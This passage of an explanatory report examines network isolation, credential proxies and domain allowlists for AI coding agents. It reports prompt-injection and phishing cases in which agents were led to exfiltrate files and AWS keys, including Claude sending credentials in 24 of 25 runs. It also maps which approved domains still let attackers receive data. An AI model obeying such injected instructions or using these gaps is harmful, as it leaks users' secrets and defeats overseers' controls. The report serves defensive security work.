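### The session-token proxy

Anthropic's fix relies on a session token, a temporary credential that ties requests to one user's session. Cowork runs Claude's code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user's login details stay outside the virtual machine, which receives only the session token, with narrower rights.

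A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts each request to Anthropic's API and checks its credential. It forwards only requests that carry the session's own token, so a request with any other key, such as the one used in PromptArmor's attack, never leaves the computer. The proxy also blocks certain request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

Anthropic could not have made this check on its servers. An upload with the attacker's key is a valid request from a customer, and the information showing that it came from a virtual machine Cowork had started for someone else exists only on the user's side.

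The same check is much harder to apply to other companies' domains. Programs normally encrypt web traffic all the way to the server, so a proxy in between can read the host's name but not the key or the contents. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, the sandbox software the company publishes for Claude Code filters connections by host name and does not decrypt them by default. If a hijacked agent uploads files to an attacker's GitHub account, such a proxy can detect only a connection to GitHub. Even a proxy that decrypted the traffic might not be able to identify which accounts were the user's.

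The fix is also new custom software. Anthropic says that the established isolation tools it used held up, but that its own allowlist proxy failed.

### What the other remedies block

The table compares four remedies against the three ways of receiving data that attackers used in 2025 and early 2026.

| Remedy | Attacker's server on a shared domain | Attacker's account on an approved service | Public service that records requests |
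|---|---|---|---|
| Exact host names | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Read-only request methods | Open to data in web addresses | Uploads blocked | Open to data in web addresses |
| Decrypting and inspecting traffic | Open without further rules | Blocked if the proxy knows the user's account | Blocked only by a rule for that service |
| Keeping credentials outside the sandbox | Protects keys, not files | Protects keys, not files | Protects keys, not files |

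Allowlisting exact host names would have stopped the azure.com attack. PromptArmor gives a similar warning about amazonaws.com, because any Amazon cloud customer, including an attacker, can create storage under that domain. But to list exact names, users must know in advance which addresses their project needs.

Exact domain names work better combined with read-only methods, which OpenAI offers in Codex's cloud version. Exact names keep the attacker's server off the list, and read-only methods prevent uploads to the attacker's account. The main remaining gap is an approved service that shows strangers the requests it receives, such as Google Forms, because a read-only request can still carry data in its web address.

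A proxy has to decrypt traffic even to apply a method limit, because the method is inside the encrypted request. According to Anthropic's guide, the operator runs the proxy outside the agent's container and installs a certificate inside it, so that the agent's programs accept the proxy in place of the real server. Some programs ignore the usual proxy settings, and the operator has to redirect their traffic separately. Somebody must then write the rules, which can refuse an upload or compare an account name but may not detect stolen source code that the agent has encoded first.

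Vendors and independent developers agree on keeping credentials outside the sandbox more than on any other remedy. Usually, a proxy beyond the agent's reach adds the key to each approved request, much like the network secrets in the rebuilt Codex cloud. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes three prototypes that work this way with the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. OpenAI recommends a similar "credential broker" to developers who run its agents in their own environments. One key stays readable inside the environment, but it only authorises the connection to OpenAI.

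Having a proxy add credentials to requests, so that the agent never sees them, would have protected the Amazon keys in the Antigravity attack. It would not have protected the loan estimate in the Cowork attack, because the agent needed to read that file to do its job. It also doesn't stop the agent from misusing a credential. If the proxy adds the user's GitHub credential to every request to GitHub, an injected instruction could make the agent publish private code through the user's own account. Anthropic tells operators to check for this risk whenever an agent has broad permissions on an approved domain.

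### Questions to ask about a domain

PromptArmor's May 2026 guide suggests questions that apply much the same idea to individual domains. Does the service give customers their own addresses whose traffic they can monitor? Does it have an API that would accept data sent with an attacker's key? Could the agent submit data to an attacker-controlled place on the service? Is the domain's owner untrustworthy?

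npm, GitHub and Google Docs all have reputable owners, but each fails at least one of the other tests: strangers can publish on the first two, and the third shares its domain with Google Forms. On GitHub, an attacker could also leave further instructions for a hijacked agent to collect.

Many coding agents need npm or GitHub, so the questions are more useful for choosing extra limits than for rejecting domains. npm is easier to limit because installing packages mostly requires downloads, and read-only HTTP methods allow those while blocking publication. A project that installs everything before the model takes control may not need npm afterwards. GitHub is harder to limit because an agent that uploads its own changes must be able to send data there. An organisation may be able to leave Google Docs off the allowlist unless the agent's work depends on it.

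In May, OpenAI (2026) described how its own staff run Codex. The company allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Its sample configuration automatically allows only a Microsoft login address and OpenAI's own subdomains, and it blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text. The sample is far stricter than the 71-domain preset that OpenAI offered customers.

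Even the short list needs the scrutiny that Anthropic had to give its own domain, because OpenAI's customers also share an API address. OpenAI's post doesn't mention checking whose account a request uses. OpenAI also has a second AI agent approve some requests that cross the sandbox boundary, so this protection again depends on a model's judgement.

### Default settings in late 2026

Claude Code has a sandbox for commands it runs on a developer's own computer, but it is off by default, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Without it, users rely largely on approval prompts, and Anthropic reported in May that users approved about 93% of these prompts. The sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%, so turning it on can make the agent safer and less tiresome to use.

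Once the sandbox is on, the list of allowed domains starts empty. A proxy on the computer checks each connection, and the user's permission mode determines what happens when a command tries to reach an unlisted host. The list covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's web-fetch tool follows its own permission rules, so approving a domain for commands does not limit web fetching to that domain.

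By default, sandboxed commands can also read most files on the computer, including those that hold login credentials. Users can change this default, but it fits poorly with Anthropic's own advice to keep credentials out of the agent's reach.

Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's servers have a different default. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a standard environment with "Limited" network access, which allows connections to package registries and other domains on a list that Anthropic supplies. Users can deny network access instead, or store "network secrets" that a session can use but not read.

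On a developer's computer, Codex starts with no network access. OpenAI provides a proxy that enforces a domain list, but it is also off by default, according to the June 2026 copy of the Codex documentation. A user who turns on network access without the proxy lets Codex's commands reach the whole internet, and somebody who only wants to install a package could easily do this. With the proxy on, the domain list starts empty. Like Claude Code, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer by default, as OpenAI explains in its account of the Windows sandbox.

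*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 18 November 2026) presents OpenAI's local sandbox as a way to run commands within file and network limits that the user controls. OpenAI describes the sandbox as one layer of a defence built on the model's training. Codex users, like Claude Code users, still have to decide which domains are safe enough to approve.

### The case for a limit outside the model

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 is the clearest argument for network isolation. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, disguised as an ordinary request for help. Most of the prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step asked Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials, encode them and send them to an outside server. The employee ran it. Across 25 runs of the prompt, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

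Anthropic's model-level defences check actions against what the user wants, and in this case the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would work, namely network controls that block the upload regardless of its apparent purpose and file permissions that prevent access to the credentials. The 25 runs show that a model can fail almost every time when a harmful request appears to come from its user, but they all used one prompt, so they don't show how often phishing in general would succeed.

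The same case shows why the details of the limit matter. Claude Code's sandbox leaves the credentials file readable by default. An employee deceived into believing the task is legitimate may well say yes if the software prompts them to allow the connection. A rule the employee can't override is safer, as long as the attacker can't receive data at any approved domain.

Models do much better against instructions from other people. Anthropic reports that, on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in around 5–6% of cases when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. The second figure can't be calculated from the first as if the attempts were independent, because the attacker learns from failures and similar attempts may fail for the same reason. The second figure is more informative about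 a persistent attacker, although a real attacker may not see how the agent responded to each attempt.

These rates make training worthwhile, though not sufficient alone. They also weaken Anthropic's conclusion that the model's defences could not have helped in either the phishing exercise or the Cowork attack. That conclusion is reasonable for the phishing prompt, but in the Cowork attack the instructions came from a stranger's file, and Claude had often refused similar instructions in Rehberger's tests. When an attacker finds a usable function on an approved domain, the model's resistance may be the only defence left.

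Willison adds that a sandbox works regardless of which model the agent uses. He thinks this matters most for people who want to use cheaper or locally run models, since these make more mistakes and are easier to fool. In his simplest demonstration, the user turns off the agent's built-in tools so that it can act only through the sandbox, which has no network access unless the user allows it. Such limits work only if the software enforces them correctly and covers every channel the agent can use, and products have had gaps in both.

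### What restriction costs

Isolation reduces what coding agents can do, which gives vendors a reason not to turn it on for everyone. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, August 2026) measured this reduction. It tested twelve agents, each a model paired with the software that operates it, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of work done through typed commands. Each agent attempted each task three times under three levels of restriction.

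At the loosest level, agents had administrator rights and full internet access. The middle level removed only the administrator rights. The strictest level tightened privileges further, made most of the file system read-only and sent all traffic through a proxy that allowed 205 domains. The researchers did not tell the agents about the limits, and a blocked request failed with an ordinary error.

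Under the strictest level, every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. The drop in success rate ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. The increase in average cost per task ranged from 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 167% for Grok 4.5.

The network limit probably caused only a small part of the lost success. Seven tasks became impossible at the strictest level, six of them because they required writing to locked folders. The allowlist alone ruled out only one, which needed a file from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when agents lost administrator rights. It fell another 1.8 points, to 65.1%, at the strictest level, which added the allowlist, the locked files and extra privilege limits.

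Network blocks wasted agents' effort. Of the 2,051 trials with complete records at the strictest level, 500 had at least one blocked request, and those 500 averaged 10.5 blocked requests each. In one statistics task, agents usually failed to reach the main download site for the software they needed and tried other sites until they found it in an approved repository. Agents rarely gave up early. Most of the additional failures came from agents running out of time or producing a wrong answer.

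Davidovich and colleagues measured the downsides of these restrictions but did not test whether they would stop an attack. Their allowlist, adapted from the default for Claude Code's cloud sessions, included every subdomain of amazonaws.com. Attackers can exploit that entry, as PromptArmor warned, but the researchers' own solutions to two tasks also relied on it to download an AI model and protein data from Amazon's storage. Such legitimate uses help explain why a broad entry like this can stay on a general list.

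The list also fit the tasks poorly, omitting 21 of the 30 domains used in the benchmark's reference solutions. The researchers left these out deliberately to avoid tailoring the list to the test. A development team can tailor its list, and if it approves only the addresses its own project uses, it may lose less work than these agents did and give an attacker fewer places to receive data.
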